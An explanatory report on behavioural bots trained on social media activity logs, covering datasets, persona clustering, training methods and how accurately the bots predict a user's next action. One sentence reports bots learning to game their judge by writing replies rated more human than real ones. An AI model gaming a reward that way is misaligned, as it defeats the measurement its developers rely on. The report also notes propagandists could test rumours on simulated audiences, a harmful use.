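# Behavioural bots trained on social media activity: how well they predict engagement and how they could be misused

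## What is a behavioural bot, and what does an activity log record?

A behavioural bot is a software agent trained on records of what real people did on a social media platform to predict what a user will do next. Given a user's past activity and the posts now on their screen, it outputs an action, such as a like, reply, follow or block. Some bots also write the text of the reply. Many use a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, because it can process a person's old posts and a new conversation together. A behavioural bot doesn't need an account on any platform. Most of those in the research literature run on stored data and don't interact with users.

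In everyday use, a "bot" is an automated account that posts spam or propaganda. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2026) uses the term "social bot" for any automated software that mimics human behaviour on a platform, from simple scripts to language models, and includes harmless customer-service accounts along with malicious ones. A behavioural bot is defined by where its behaviour came from, not where it acts, so one that runs a live account is also a social bot. Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* warns of AI personas that imitate real users far better than the old "copy-paste bots" did, but an account can pass for human without having learned from any particular person's record.

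Other behavioural bots are chatbots with an invented persona. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), each agent receives a prompt containing a name, age, gender and education, a list of posts, and an instruction to behave as it would on the real Twitter. The agent then likes, comments, reposts or follows. Because the persona is not based on a real person, there is no record to check individual likes against.

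Researchers also run test accounts, or "sock puppets", to find out what a platform recommends to different kinds of user. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes some of these accounts as passive and others as following a fixed script. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), a study that used such accounts on TikTok, acknowledges that real users are less single-minded and respond to signals the accounts lack. Morosini and colleagues replaced the script with a language model, which chose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days around and after the 2024 US election. These accounts are close to behavioural bots, but their 14 personas came from census and survey data, and none of them learned from anyone's activity log. That is adequate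 for an audit, which only needs behaviour to stay constant while the age, gender or location visible to the platform changes.

### What a log holds

An activity log is a time-ordered record of what users did. The invented example below covers two days for a user called Mara on a platform like Bluesky, a Twitter-like network whose data are largely public.

| | Time | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
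| 1 | Mon 08:02 | like | a friend's photo of a flooded street |
| 2 | Mon 08:03 | repost | the city council's flood warning |
| 3 | Mon 08:03 | follow | the city council |
| 4 | Mon 12:41 | reply: "Which bridge is shut?" | a local reporter's post on road closures |
| 5 | Mon 12:44 | like | the reporter's answer |
| 6 | Mon 21:15 | post: "Still no bus on Route 9" | none |
| 7 | Tue 08:05 | like | a joke about buses |
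| 8 | Tue 08:06 | unlike | the same joke |
| 9 | Tue 19:30 | quote: "Three years late" | a politician's post on flood spending |
| 10 | Tue 19:31 | block | a stranger who replied to the quote |

Every row except the sixth is engagement, meaning a recorded action on a post or its author. Predicting row 10 from the nine rows before it and the stranger's reply is an example of next-action prediction, the task on which researchers usually train and test these bots. *BluePrint* (Bück-Kaeffer, Chooi and colleagues, 2025) provides a public dataset for this task, built from Bluesky posts about Canadian politics in March 2025. The dataset holds 6.8 million actions by 236,331 users and includes every type of action in Mara's log. Just over half of the actions are follows, and nearly all the rest are likes and new posts. Only 805 are blocks, about one action in 8,500, so a bot has very little data from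 which to learn when someone like Mara will block a stranger.

The larger problem is that the logs outsiders can get usually omit exposure, meaning which posts appeared in front of a user, whether or not the user reacted. Mara may have scrolled past thirty posts between 08:02 and 08:03 on Monday, and none of them would have a row in the log. Greenwood and Garg (2026) run a Bluesky feed of posts about research papers, so they can see which posts it shows. In *Paper Skygest*, they report that users on average liked less than 1% of the paper posts shown to them. At that rate, Mara's three likes would imply that she was shown more than 300 posts.

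Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note that the logs in *PsyMemBehav*, which cover 5,862 users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter, cannot distinguish a thread the user never saw from one the user saw and ignored. *Predicting Social Media User Actions* (2025) reports the same limitation in its Bluesky data, where every example ends in some action, although doing nothing may well be the most common choice on the platform. A bot trained on such data can estimate what Mara will do if she reacts. Whether she will react at all is a separate question, and probably the more important one for predicting how far a post will spread.

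Logs also don't record why users act. Mara followed the council within a minute of reposting its warning, which suggests that the warning prompted the follow, but a colleague might have recommended the account. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues treat every follow or block as a response to the target's most recent post, and acknowledge that this may misstate the motive. Zhang and colleagues use a second language model to write the missing reasons. They give it the situation and the user's action, have it write reasoning that would lead from the situation to the action, and train their bot on the result. They do not claim that this is what the user actually thought.

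A log also records only what happens on the platform. Mara may have watched the council meeting on YouTube or heard about the bus from a neighbour. Some actions on the platform are missing too. Bluesky keeps mutes private, so if Mara mutes the reporter, the public log will show only that her likes and replies stopped. Not every "user" is a person, either. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues did not separate automated accounts from human ones, and bots could heavily contaminate the data from some parts of Bluesky. Greenwood and Garg traced about 96% of the posts linking to one large preprint server to accounts that were visibly bots.

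### Who holds the exposure records

Platforms record which posts each user has seen. X's notes to its published feed code (X, 2026) list filters that drop posts a user has already seen or recently received, which requires a record of both. The notes also list fifteen reactions that the ranking model predicts for each post, including lingering on it and muting its author. As far as Greenwood and Garg know, social media companies have not generally released such view records for individual users and posts. Outsiders therefore have three main ways to get data.

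One source of activity logs is Bluesky's public "firehose", a live stream of public events such as posts, likes and follows. Failla and Rossetti (2024), in *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight*, assembled the complete post history of more than 4 million Bluesky users, 81% of all accounts at the time. The firehose doesn't record which posts users see. But Bluesky lets anyone host a custom feed, and whenever a user opens one, the host receives the user's identifier and sends back a ranked list of posts, which the host can log. Greenwood and Garg used this method to obtain exposure records without a platform's help, though only for their own feed. Their records include some overcounting because Bluesky sometimes loads a feed before anyone looks at it.

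Official research interfaces are a second route. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers access to publicly accessible data, which hardly includes what one person scrolled past. The interfaces also omit some posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, recorded everything that TikTok and Instagram sent to two test accounts during election periods, over 4,000 posts, then looked for those posts through the official interfaces. Up to about half were unavailable. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 data fields, while the research interface offered 100.

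The third route is donation. European data protection law entitles users to a copy of their own data, which they can pass on to researchers. In *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), participants received $15 for their TikTok files, which list every video they had seen and, separately, the ones they had liked or shared. Comparing these lists shows which videos each person saw but did not like or share, so a donated TikTok history can supply the exposure data missing from Bluesky's public stream. The files do not record viewing time directly, so *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) had to infer it from the gaps between start times. How far back the files go depends on the company. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2025) found watch histories of about six months from TikTok, at most two weeks from Instagram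 and the account's whole lifetime from YouTube. Donors are also volunteers, who may differ from people who refuse to share their viewing history.

### One person, one cluster, or one model for everyone

The amount of data per user largely determines what kind of bot a developer can build. With a long record for each person, a developer can build one bot per person. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) does this for members of Congress, who tweet a great deal, and uses the tweets its language models generate to predict roll-call votes. Most people leave much shorter records. Users in the BluePrint data average 29 actions, too few to train a separate model for each person.

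Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues therefore pool users into persona clusters, groups of similar users that share one model. They turn each person's posts, quotes and reposts into a numerical summary of topic and style, then group people with similar summaries. They prepared versions with 2, 25, 100 and 1,000 clusters, and in the 25-cluster version a cluster averages about 9,450 people. Pooling gives each model more data to learn from and avoids simulating identifiable individuals who never agreed to it, but the bot then predicts the behaviour of a typical cluster member. Likes and follows play no part in the grouping, so two users with the same interests but very different habits can end up in one cluster.

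The last option is to give one general model a person's history when it makes a prediction. Zhang and colleagues have roughly 950 actions per user. They give their model a profile of 41 traits that a language model inferred from the user's past, the five past actions that best match the current thread by keyword, and the thread itself. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) imitates X users more simply, using posts paired with the user's actual replies as examples. Such a model counts as a behavioural bot because its predictions draw on a real person's log, even if the developer didn't train a separate model for that person.

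### Predicting a person, a crowd or a change

Developers test these bots on held-out data, which are records not used in training. With Mara's log, they might train a bot on rows 1 to 7 and have it predict rows 8 to 10. The test rows must also be kept out of any profile the bot is given. If someone wrote Mara's profile from all ten rows and included "blocks strangers who argue", the bot would get row 10 right because the profile contained the answer. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by building each profile only from history before the cut-off.

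A good score on such a test shows that a bot can predict what individuals do under the conditions in which the log was recorded. Predicting a crowd's totals is a different task, and a bot can be good at one without being good at the other. Suppose each of 100 users will either like a post or reply to it, with a 70% chance of liking and a 30% chance of replying. A bot that always predicts the likelier action will be right about roughly 70 users, but it will predict no replies when there will be about 30. A bot that picks at random with the same 70/30 odds will get the totals about right, but it will be right about only 58 or so of the individual users.

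Predicting the effect of an intervention, a deliberate change to what users see, is even harder. Greenwood and Garg found that users were four times more likely to like the post at the top of their feed than one that never rose above fifth place. They point out that part of that gap may have other causes, but a log reflects the order of the feed as well as the user's tastes. Testing a bot on held-out rows from the same feed therefore can't show how users would behave if the order changed. The direct test is an experiment that changes the feed for some real users and compares their behaviour with the forecast.

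Survey research suggests that models can predict people's answers fairly well but still miss many behavioural effects. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) describes models of individual people, each built from more than 500 of that person's answers. The models predicted answers with 71.7% accuracy, nearly 88% of people's own consistency when they answer the same questions twice. But they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that the researchers evaluated.

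A forecast of engagement alone is useful to very different people, because it lets them try something out before any real user sees it. X orders its feed by a weighted sum of predicted reactions. Researchers can study misinformation or coordinated manipulation in a simulation when an experiment on people would be, according to Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, impractical or ethically risky. The advertising group WPP, in *The adventures of AI agents on social media*, calibrates simulated users against real engagement figures, partly to test advertisements. A propagandist could use a simulated audience, a set of bots that estimates how a real group would react, to compare fifty versions of a rumour and keep the one with the most predicted reposts. That would not show whether the rumour changes anyone's mind, but reach alone may be enough for the propagandist. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues acknowledge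 this dual use of their work, and they released the anonymised records but not the bots they had trained on them.

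## How is a log turned into a bot that predicts the next action?

Anyone training a bot to predict "the next action" first has to settle what the bot receives and what it must output. Zhang and colleagues write these as:

x = (profile, memory, thread, candidates)

y = (target, action, reply)

The profile is a description of the user inferred from earlier activity, and the memory is a few past actions relevant to the current situation. The thread is the post on screen with its visible comments, and the candidates are the items in that thread the user could react to. The bot picks a target first, then an action, and writes a reply only if the action needs one. A well-written reply is still wrong if the real user would have replied to someone else or just pressed like.

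Mara, whose ten-row log appears above, provides an example. At 08:05 on Wednesday the local reporter posts "Council votes tonight: scrap Route 9?" The post already has two comments, one from a bus driver ("They cut the evening service last year") and one from a stranger ("Nobody rides it anyway"). The post and its two comments are the three candidates. At 08:09 Mara replies to the reporter, "What time is the vote?" The correct output is y = (the reporter's post, reply, "What time is the vote?").

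Many bots predict only part of the next action. In the BluePrint data of Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, each example leads up to an action on one particular post, so the bot doesn't choose a target. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, also fix the type of action, so the user always replies and the bot predicts only the words. Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Behavior Simulation with Role-Playing Large Language Model on Social Media*, turn each behaviour into multiple-choice questions about its object, type and content. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of these parts the bot had to predict.

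### From raw events to training examples

Developers translate a platform's events into the smaller set of actions that their bot can output. Two schemes treat Mara's log quite differently:

| Event in Mara's log | Zhang and colleagues | Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| like | Like | like |
| repost | Repost | repost |
| reply | Comment | reply |
| quote | Repost | quote |
| original post | background only | post |
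| follow | no label | follow |
| unlike | no label | unlike |
| block | no label | block |

The three-action scheme turns six of Mara's ten rows into training examples and records her sarcastic quote of the politician as a repost, without her words. The finer scheme keeps all ten rows, but several of its actions are so rare that a bot can barely learn them.

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues then arrange the events into threads. A thread starts with a post, may include more posts, and ends with the action to predict. They label each thread with the persona cluster of the user who took that last action, so Mara's reply trains the bot for Mara's cluster, whoever wrote the original post.

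Choosing the candidates is harder because the logs don't record what the user saw. Zhang and colleagues use the visible post and comments. Li and colleagues construct wrong answers for their multiple-choice questions by collecting other items from the times and communities in which the user was active, measuring how closely each resembles the correct answer, and sampling three close matches. This makes the questions harder than random alternatives would, but picking one item out of four is still much easier than picking one out of everything Mara scrolled past that morning.

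Developers also discard many users at this stage. Li and colleagues require at least 70 recorded behaviours per person and exclude extremely busy accounts, which several people may share. Schwager and colleagues keep only direct replies to posts or articles, remove exchanges containing links or images, and drop anyone with fewer than four exchanges left. These bots therefore learn mostly from people who write a lot in public. Both groups would exclude Mara, who has only one reply.

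### Grouping users by what they write

To build their persona clusters, Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and average each user's lists. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers without clear meanings, but suppose there were only two, one for local services and one for irritation. Mara's repost of the flood warning might score (0.9, 0.1), her complaint about the bus (0.7, 0.5) and her quote of the politician (0.5, 0.9). Her average would be (0.7, 0.5).

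The k-means algorithm sorts users into k clusters based on these averages. It places k centres, assigns every user to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its users, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. With centres at (0.8, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.6), Mara is 0.14 away from the first and 0.61 from the second, so she joins the first cluster. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues use a variant that puts at least ten users in every cluster.

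The number of groups is largely the developer's choice. In one dataset, two groups scored best on a standard measure of how cleanly groups separate, but its developers added versions with more groups to give simulations more specific types of user. Averaging a user's posts can also misrepresent them, because someone who writes half about hockey and half about budgets gets an average between the two, possibly near people who write about neither.

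### Splitting by time and by user

Suppose a developer tests a bot on Mara's Wednesday reply, and the training data include Thursday's posts from neighbours complaining about the vote. The bot has then learned from events that happened after she replied. It may have learned which arguments became popular, or that Route 9 was about to become the week's main topic. Its test score will be better than it could achieve if it had to predict her reply on Wednesday morning, without the later posts.

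This mistake is common in recommender research, a field with much the same prediction problem. The usual split, leave-one-out, trains on all but each user's last few actions and tests on the final one. Because users' records end on different dates, one user's test action can come before another user's training actions. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) found that 77.3% of 75 papers from three leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 used some form of leave-one-out. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) warns that some splits that keep each user's actions in order still have this flaw.

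The remedy is to set one cut-off date for all users and keep all later actions out of training. The bot may still use Mara's newest rows as input when it predicts her next one, since a deployed bot would have them too. Gusak and colleagues consider it most realistic to test every action after the cut-off in turn, adding each one to the history before testing the next, though this takes more computing than testing one action per user.

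Many developers also test the bot on users who were not in its training data. Zhang and colleagues train on 5,000 people and use another 862 for validation and testing. Schwager and colleagues split users 3,800 to 650 in each of three languages. If Mara were in both sets, the bot could do well by memorising her favourite phrases. With an unfamiliar user, it has to rely on the profile and history in its input. This is the right test for a general model meant to imitate anybody, but a bot built from one person's record can only be tested on that person's later actions.

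Separating users doesn't fix the problem with time. In *OmniSimulator*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) train and test on different users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, but draw both groups from overlapping periods. They acknowledge that their test therefore doesn't show whether the bot would work in a later period. Cluster labels can also leak information from the future. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues average everything a user wrote during the collection month, so the label attached to an action on the 3rd reflects what that person wrote on the 28th.

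### Repeating past frequencies

The simplest bot repeats Mara's past pattern of activity. Blythe, Bollenbacher and colleagues (2019), in *Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem*, built such bots for a forecasting challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They simulated about 3 million users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For each user, they computed an overall rate of activity and the share of each type of action. The bot then drew actions at random in those proportions.

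Mara took ten actions in two days, a rate of five per day. Three were likes, so the bot gives a like a 30% chance, and each of the seven other types gets 10%. Blythe and colleagues tried several ways of adding a target. Their basic version draws the action and the target separately. The reporter was the target of two of the nine actions Mara aimed at someone, so this version gives her a 1/10 × 2/9 = 1/45 chance of blocking the reporter, which she has never done. A second version draws the two as a pair, so it gives zero probability to that block and to anything else she hasn't done yet.

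To let users discover new repositories, a third version sometimes picks another user who worked on the same repository, then picks a repository from that user's history. For Mara, this would mean finding someone else who reads the reporter and choosing one of that person's other favourites. In a related model by Blythe and colleagues, the influence of past activity on which users act also halves every 30 days.

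Frequencies can also determine when a more elaborate bot is active. *OASIS* (2024), a simulator for up to a million language-model users, calculates a bot's chance of being active in each hour of the day by dividing its user's activity in that hour by that of the hour's most active user. If Mara has five actions in the 08:00 hour and the most active user has ten, her bot has a 50% chance of being active then. A language model then selects its action.

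None of these frequencies depend on what the reporter wrote, so the bot's best guess for Mara on Wednesday is a like, whatever the post is about.

### Looking up how similar users reacted

A second method looks at how other people reacted to the same post and uses nothing from Mara's own record except her cluster. In *Predicting Social Media User Actions*, Benjamin White and Anastasia Shimorina built a table counting how each cluster had responded to each post in the BluePrint data. Suppose 20 people in Mara's cluster have already reacted to the reporter's post, 18 by liking it and 2 by blocking the reporter. Likes then make up 18/20 = 90% of the cluster's reactions.

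White and Shimorina accept such a vote within a cluster if it has at least ten voters and the winning action gets more than 85% of the votes. The bot therefore predicts that Mara will like the post. If her cluster hadn't supplied enough votes, the bot would have pooled the votes from all 25 clusters and raised the threshold to 90%. When the winner is a rare action, 70% is enough in either case, because none of their trained models was more than 70% accurate on rare actions.

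The 90% is a share of the people who reacted. If 2,000 members of the cluster saw the post, only about 1% reacted, which the vote doesn't measure. The vote also works only if the table contains the exact post and people have already reacted to it, so it can't be used to test a message before publication.

White and Shimorina use the lookup as one stage in a longer pipeline. A simple rule first predicts "reply" for every thread of three or more messages, because every such thread in the training data ended in a reply. The rule is useful for this dataset but would not be expected to hold for Bluesky users in general. Together, the rule and the lookup decide about 23% of cases, and trained classifiers handle the rest.

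### Decision trees on text and time

A decision tree sorts examples with a series of yes-or-no tests on numerical features. White and Shimorina use LightGBM, a program that builds many small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. They train a separate set of trees for each persona cluster. Each set predicts a follow, a like, or "other", which covers ten rarer actions.

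The features include counts of keywords from eleven broad topics and of simpler things such as words, digits and question marks. The reporter's post has six words, one digit, one question mark and perhaps two political keywords. Other features are the time the post appeared, the time the user reacted, and the gap between the two, which for Mara is four minutes. One tree might test whether the gap was under a minute (no), whether the post contains a question mark (yes) and whether it has a political keyword (yes). After adding up the results from all the trees, the bot might give "other" a probability of 50%, "like" 40% and "follow" 10%.

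Without correction, the trees would hardly ever choose "other". In the full training set, 68.2% of actions are follows, 28.7% are likes, and the ten rare actions together make up about 3.1%. A bot that separated likes from follows perfectly but never predicted a rare action would still be right nearly 97% of the time. White and Shimorina therefore weight each class by the inverse of its frequency in the cluster. In a cluster with the same proportions as the full training set, an error on a rare action would count about 22 times as much as an error on a follow (68.2/3.1).

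Cases that the trees label "other" go to a neural network that picks one of the ten rare actions. The network combines a text embedding with twelve time features. To train it, White and Shimorina add a focal loss, which reduces the contribution of examples the network already gets right. They multiply the usual loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gives to the correct action. An example with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, while one with p = 0.1 keeps 81%.

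For Mara, the network might correctly predict "reply". GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model, then writes the text. Its prompt contains the thread and an instruction to act as a politically liberal social media user, but nothing about Mara, so the reply isn't tailored to her style.

The time features have a more serious problem. Mara's four-minute gap exists only because she reacted, so nobody could supply it to a bot at 08:05. As built, the system is therefore closer to identifying an action that has already happened than to forecasting one. White and Shimorina recognise that the timestamps wouldn't be available outside the competition for which they built the system, and they suggest substitutes, such as whether the user already follows the author. Replacing the timestamps would be a large change, since they were among the most important features in all 25 sets of trees.

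### Prompting a language model with the past

A language model can choose the action and write the reply in a single step. The simplest version requires no training, only a description of the user in the prompt. Schwager and colleagues compare two ways of writing that description. The first gives the model up to 30 past exchanges, each a post and the user's real reply, formatted as though the model had written the replies. The second gives it a short biography that a larger model inferred from the same replies, covering demographic hints, language, worldview and behaviour.

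A biography of Mara might describe her as a bus commuter who is practical and sarcastic about local government. The exchanges would include her asking the reporter, "Which bridge is shut?" A biography is compact, but a person or model has already selected what matters about her. With the exchanges, the bot has to infer that from her actual wording.

A history can also represent posts as codes instead of ordinary text. *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling* (2026) gives each post a short code and turns the user's history into a list of verbs and codes, such as "reacted to" with a photo's code or "viewed" with a video's code. The model predicts the code of the next post the user will engage with, but it doesn't write a reply.

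To choose the five past actions that go into the prompt, Zhang and colleagues use BM25, a formula from search engines that scores each past action by the words it shares with the current thread:

score = sum over shared words of IDF × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here f is how often the word occurs in the past item, and IDF is larger for words that few items contain. The constants k and b control how much repeated words and item length matter. For an item of average length that uses each shared word once, the fraction equals 1, so the score is the sum of the IDF values. If "Route" and "9" each have an IDF of 2.1 and "council" has 1.2, Mara's "Still no bus on Route 9" scores 4.2 and the council's flood warning scores 1.2.

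Retrieving fewer than five left out useful history, and retrieving more added noise. Zhang and colleagues add no bonus for recent actions or for similar meaning. "Which bridge is shut?" shares no words with the reporter's new post, so it scores zero, though it is probably the best clue that Mara will respond with a practical question. Because word matching finds times when she discussed the same subject, it can miss times when she behaved the same way while discussing a different one.

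### Fine-tuning on recorded behaviour

Fine-tuning changes the model itself so that recorded behaviour becomes more probable. For each example, the basic loss is

loss = −log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the user's real behaviour given the input. The model produces its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss adds up over them. If the model gives "reply" a 25% probability for Mara, that token contributes −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If training raises the probability to 50%, the contribution falls to 0.69. Training repeats this over thousands of examples, adjusting the model each time to reduce the total.

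Developers differ over which tokens should count toward the loss. *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling* computes the loss only on the answer, so the model uses Mara's history to make its prediction but isn't trained to write that history. Schwager and colleagues train on the whole sequence, so the model also learns to predict the reporter's posts. Even with an answer-only loss, the action may be one token and the reply a dozen, so most of the training is on the reply's wording unless the developer gives the action extra weight.

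Full retraining takes a lot of computing power, so Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They train two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the loss above and one with a focal loss. They also mix general instruction-following examples into the training data, because a model trained only on Bluesky threads may lose the ability to follow its prompt.

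### Reconstructing the reasons

Logs don't record users' reasons, and *MIMESIS* (2026) points out that a model trained only on what users said learns to answer at once and may stop reasoning before it responds. Its remedy is to train on examples that pair the user's message with a report of the reasoning behind it. Such reports are rare, so most developers have another model write the reasons afterwards.

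In Zhang and colleagues' version, this second model, the teacher, works back from the known action and writes a trace in two parts. The first picks out the traits and memories that matter in this thread, and the second explains the choice of target and action. Mara's trace might read, "She depends on Route 9 and complained about it on Monday. She goes to this reporter for practical details, so she will ask for some here." Another model then checks that the trace is consistent with the profile, grounded in the retrieved memories and relevant to the thread, and that each of its two parts is coherent. A trace that fails any of these five checks is discarded. The bot trains on the remaining traces and their actions so that, given a new thread, it writes its own reasoning before acting.

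Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepare their bots in much the same way in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*. Li and colleagues do too, and they adjust their instructions so that the trace doesn't reveal the answer it was written to explain.

A capable model may be able to justify any action it is shown. If Mara had only liked the post, the teacher could have written that she trusts this reporter and tends to like their updates, and that trace might have passed the same five checks. Chen and colleagues therefore hide the answer from the teacher where they can. Kuaishou's records include videos that people watched without liking, so many of the researchers' examples are yes-or-no questions. The teacher writes several traces from the history alone, and the researchers keep only those that reach the true answer. If more than one does, they use the trace to which the teacher assigns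 the highest average probability. If none does, they drop the example.

This is an improvement, but it still has weaknesses. On a yes-or-no question, a teacher guessing at random in each of eight traces would get at least one right 255 times out of 256, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. Dropping the failures also removes the hardest cases, which probably include many of the moments when people act out of character. The method also doesn't work for every kind of prediction. Chen and colleagues give the teacher a rough range when the bot must predict viewing time. When it must predict text, they give the teacher the full answer, because almost no trace would otherwise end in the user's exact words.

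### Training on pairs of behaviours

After fine-tuning, a bot may produce several fluent responses to the same thread, but the basic loss does not compare them. Zhang and colleagues add a second stage in which the bot simulates a complete behaviour, including its reasoning, for each example. A language model acting as judge compares this simulation with a reference made from the user's real behaviour and a reconstructed trace. It scores both from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including the right action, a consistent stance and natural wording. The judge's input includes the type of action the user took, but not which candidate contains the real text.

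The criteria came from the bots' own failures. Zhang and colleagues had a model criticise pairs of simulated behaviours, had another condense the criticisms into ten points, and asked human annotators to check the list. The score for the right action counts double:

S = (2s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 11

Suppose the bot predicts that Mara will like the reporter's post. The judge gives it 1 for the action and 4 for everything else, a weighted average of 38/11 = 3.45. The reference, which contains her real reply, gets 5 for the action and 4 for everything else, or 46/11 = 4.18, and becomes the preferred behaviour. A wrong action with perfect marks elsewhere would score 47/11 = 4.27 and beat that reference, although Zhang and colleagues believe the double weight ensures that the action is "never outweighed by surface fluency". This should be uncommon in practice, because several other criteria also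 depend on the action and the researchers discard pairs with a small gap in scores. They also discard near-duplicates and pairs in which one side wins mainly by being longer.

Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the loss

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here w is the preferred behaviour and l the rejected one. π is the probability under the bot being trained, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from the previous stage. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the bot to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the bot gives Mara's reply a higher probability than the frozen copy does, and gives the mistaken like a lower one. Fine-tuning uses only what the user did, whereas each pair can also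 include one of the bot's own mistakes. But the preferred behaviour is whichever one the judge rates as more convincing, so it can be a simulated action rather than the real one.

Wang and colleagues argue that the same person could respond to the same post in many ways, so a bot shouldn't have to match the one reply in the log. Their judge receives the user's history along with a real and a simulated reply, and rates from 1 to 7 which seems more likely to be the real user's. The bot writes four replies per example, and training makes the better-rated ones more probable. The reward is (min(s, 5) − 1)/6, where s is the rating, so a reply that the judge can't tell apart from the real one (s = 4) gets 0.5, and the maximum is 0.67. They capped the reward because, in early experiments, bots learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

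The reply "Typical. Can we go and watch?" might sound exactly like Mara and earn the bot the full reward, even though she actually asked what time the vote was. That may be good enough for simulating a believable conversation, but predicting Mara's behaviour starts with whether she replies at all. This bot always writes a reply, and its reward doesn't depend on whether she would have answered.

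## How often do the bots predict one person's next action correctly?

The best recent result comes from Zhang and colleagues, who reported in October 2026 that their bot, PsyMemBehav, chose correctly between commenting, liking and reposting in 71.4% of test cases. Whether that is impressive depends on how well a bot could do without learning anything about the user. On some data, such a bot does very well. In one large Bluesky dataset, a bot that always answers "follow" is right 68% of the time.

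### Macro F1 and the bot that always answers "follow"

That Bluesky dataset is a version of BluePrint used in the SocialSim challenge, a 2025 competition to predict what users would do next. The organisers used macro F1 as their main measure because a bot could score well on plain accuracy while ignoring the ten rare actions.

Macro F1 starts with two numbers for each type of action. Precision is the share of the bot's predictions of that action that were correct. Recall is the share of real cases of that action that the bot found. F1 combines them:

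F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores over all types of action, so an error on a rare action lowers it much more than an error on a common one. For follows, the bot that always predicts "follow" has a precision of 0.682 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.81. It scores zero on likes and on everything else, so its macro F1 is 0.81/3 = 0.27 with these three labels and would be 0.07 with all 12 actions scored separately.

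White and Shimorina won the challenge with their pipeline from *Predicting Social Media User Actions*. The last column below gives the average F1 of the pipeline's decision trees across the 25 persona clusters.

| Action | Share of training data | F1, always "follow" | F1, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| follow | 68.2% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| like | 28.7% | 0 | 0.73 |
| ten rarer actions, grouped | 3.1% | 0 | 0.30 |
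| **macro F1** | | **0.27** | **0.64** |

The trees are clearly better than a constant guess, mostly because they can distinguish likes from follows. They are much worse at predicting rare actions. Their macro F1 ranged from 0.52 to 0.75 across clusters, while their F1 for rare actions ranged from 0 to 0.58. The zero came from a cluster with only 15,891 examples, very few of which were rare actions.

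White and Shimorina also fine-tuned two versions of RoBERTa, a fairly small text model. Both reached a macro F1 of 0.48, 16 points below the trees. The text models trained on 100,000 of the 6.4 million examples, and the trees used timestamps as well as features of the text, so the gap doesn't show that keyword counts reveal more about people than the full text of their posts.

The pipeline's lookup of other users' reactions, which decided 22% of cases, was right 85 to 90% of the time, more often than the trees. Almost all of its correct answers were common actions, and its accuracy mainly reflects how similarly people react to some posts.

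The neural network for rare actions achieved a macro F1 of 0.56 on cases already known to involve a rare action. It scored zero on three of the ten actions (undoing a repost, unblocking someone and deleting a post), so it must have averaged about 0.80 on the other seven, which include blocking. But in practice the trees have to find the rare-action cases first, and their F1 for doing so is only 0.30.

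### Clues that exist only after the action

The trees' scores also depend heavily on the timestamps, which a real forecast wouldn't have. In the first persona cluster, the time at which the user acted had the highest feature importance score (1,049). The time of the original post came second (793), and the gap between the two was sixth (615).

The timing of an action can be a strong clue to its type. White and Shimorina suggest that someone who reacts to a post within 30 seconds probably already follows its author, since they would otherwise be unlikely to have seen it so soon. An existing follower can't follow again, so the action is more likely to be a like.

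A second explanation is that Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues attached every follow to the followed account's most recent post. If Mara follows a reporter who last posted six weeks ago, the dataset will show a reaction to a six-week-old post. People probably give few likes to posts that old, so a long gap between post and reaction suggests a follow. White and Shimorina illustrate the data with a follow that came 47 days after the post. A bot could learn this pattern without learning anything about why people follow each other.

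When White and Shimorina removed the time features, the rare-action network's macro F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.42. Its weighted F1, which counts each action in proportion to its frequency, fell from 0.87 to 0.41. They made this comparison only for the rare-action network, so it isn't clear how much the trees' score of 0.64 depends on those features.

### Better imitation, same predictions

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues tested two commercial language models and their own 7-billion-parameter model on five of BluePrint's 25 clusters. They tested their own model before fine-tuning and after each of two kinds of fine-tuning. In one test, people saw a real post next to a machine-written one and tried to pick the real one. They were right 71.9% of the time against the strongest model without fine-tuning and 56.0% of the time against the best fine-tuned model. Guessing would give 50%. If people either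 recognised the machine's post or guessed, they recognised it in about 44% of pairs with the first model and 12% with the second.

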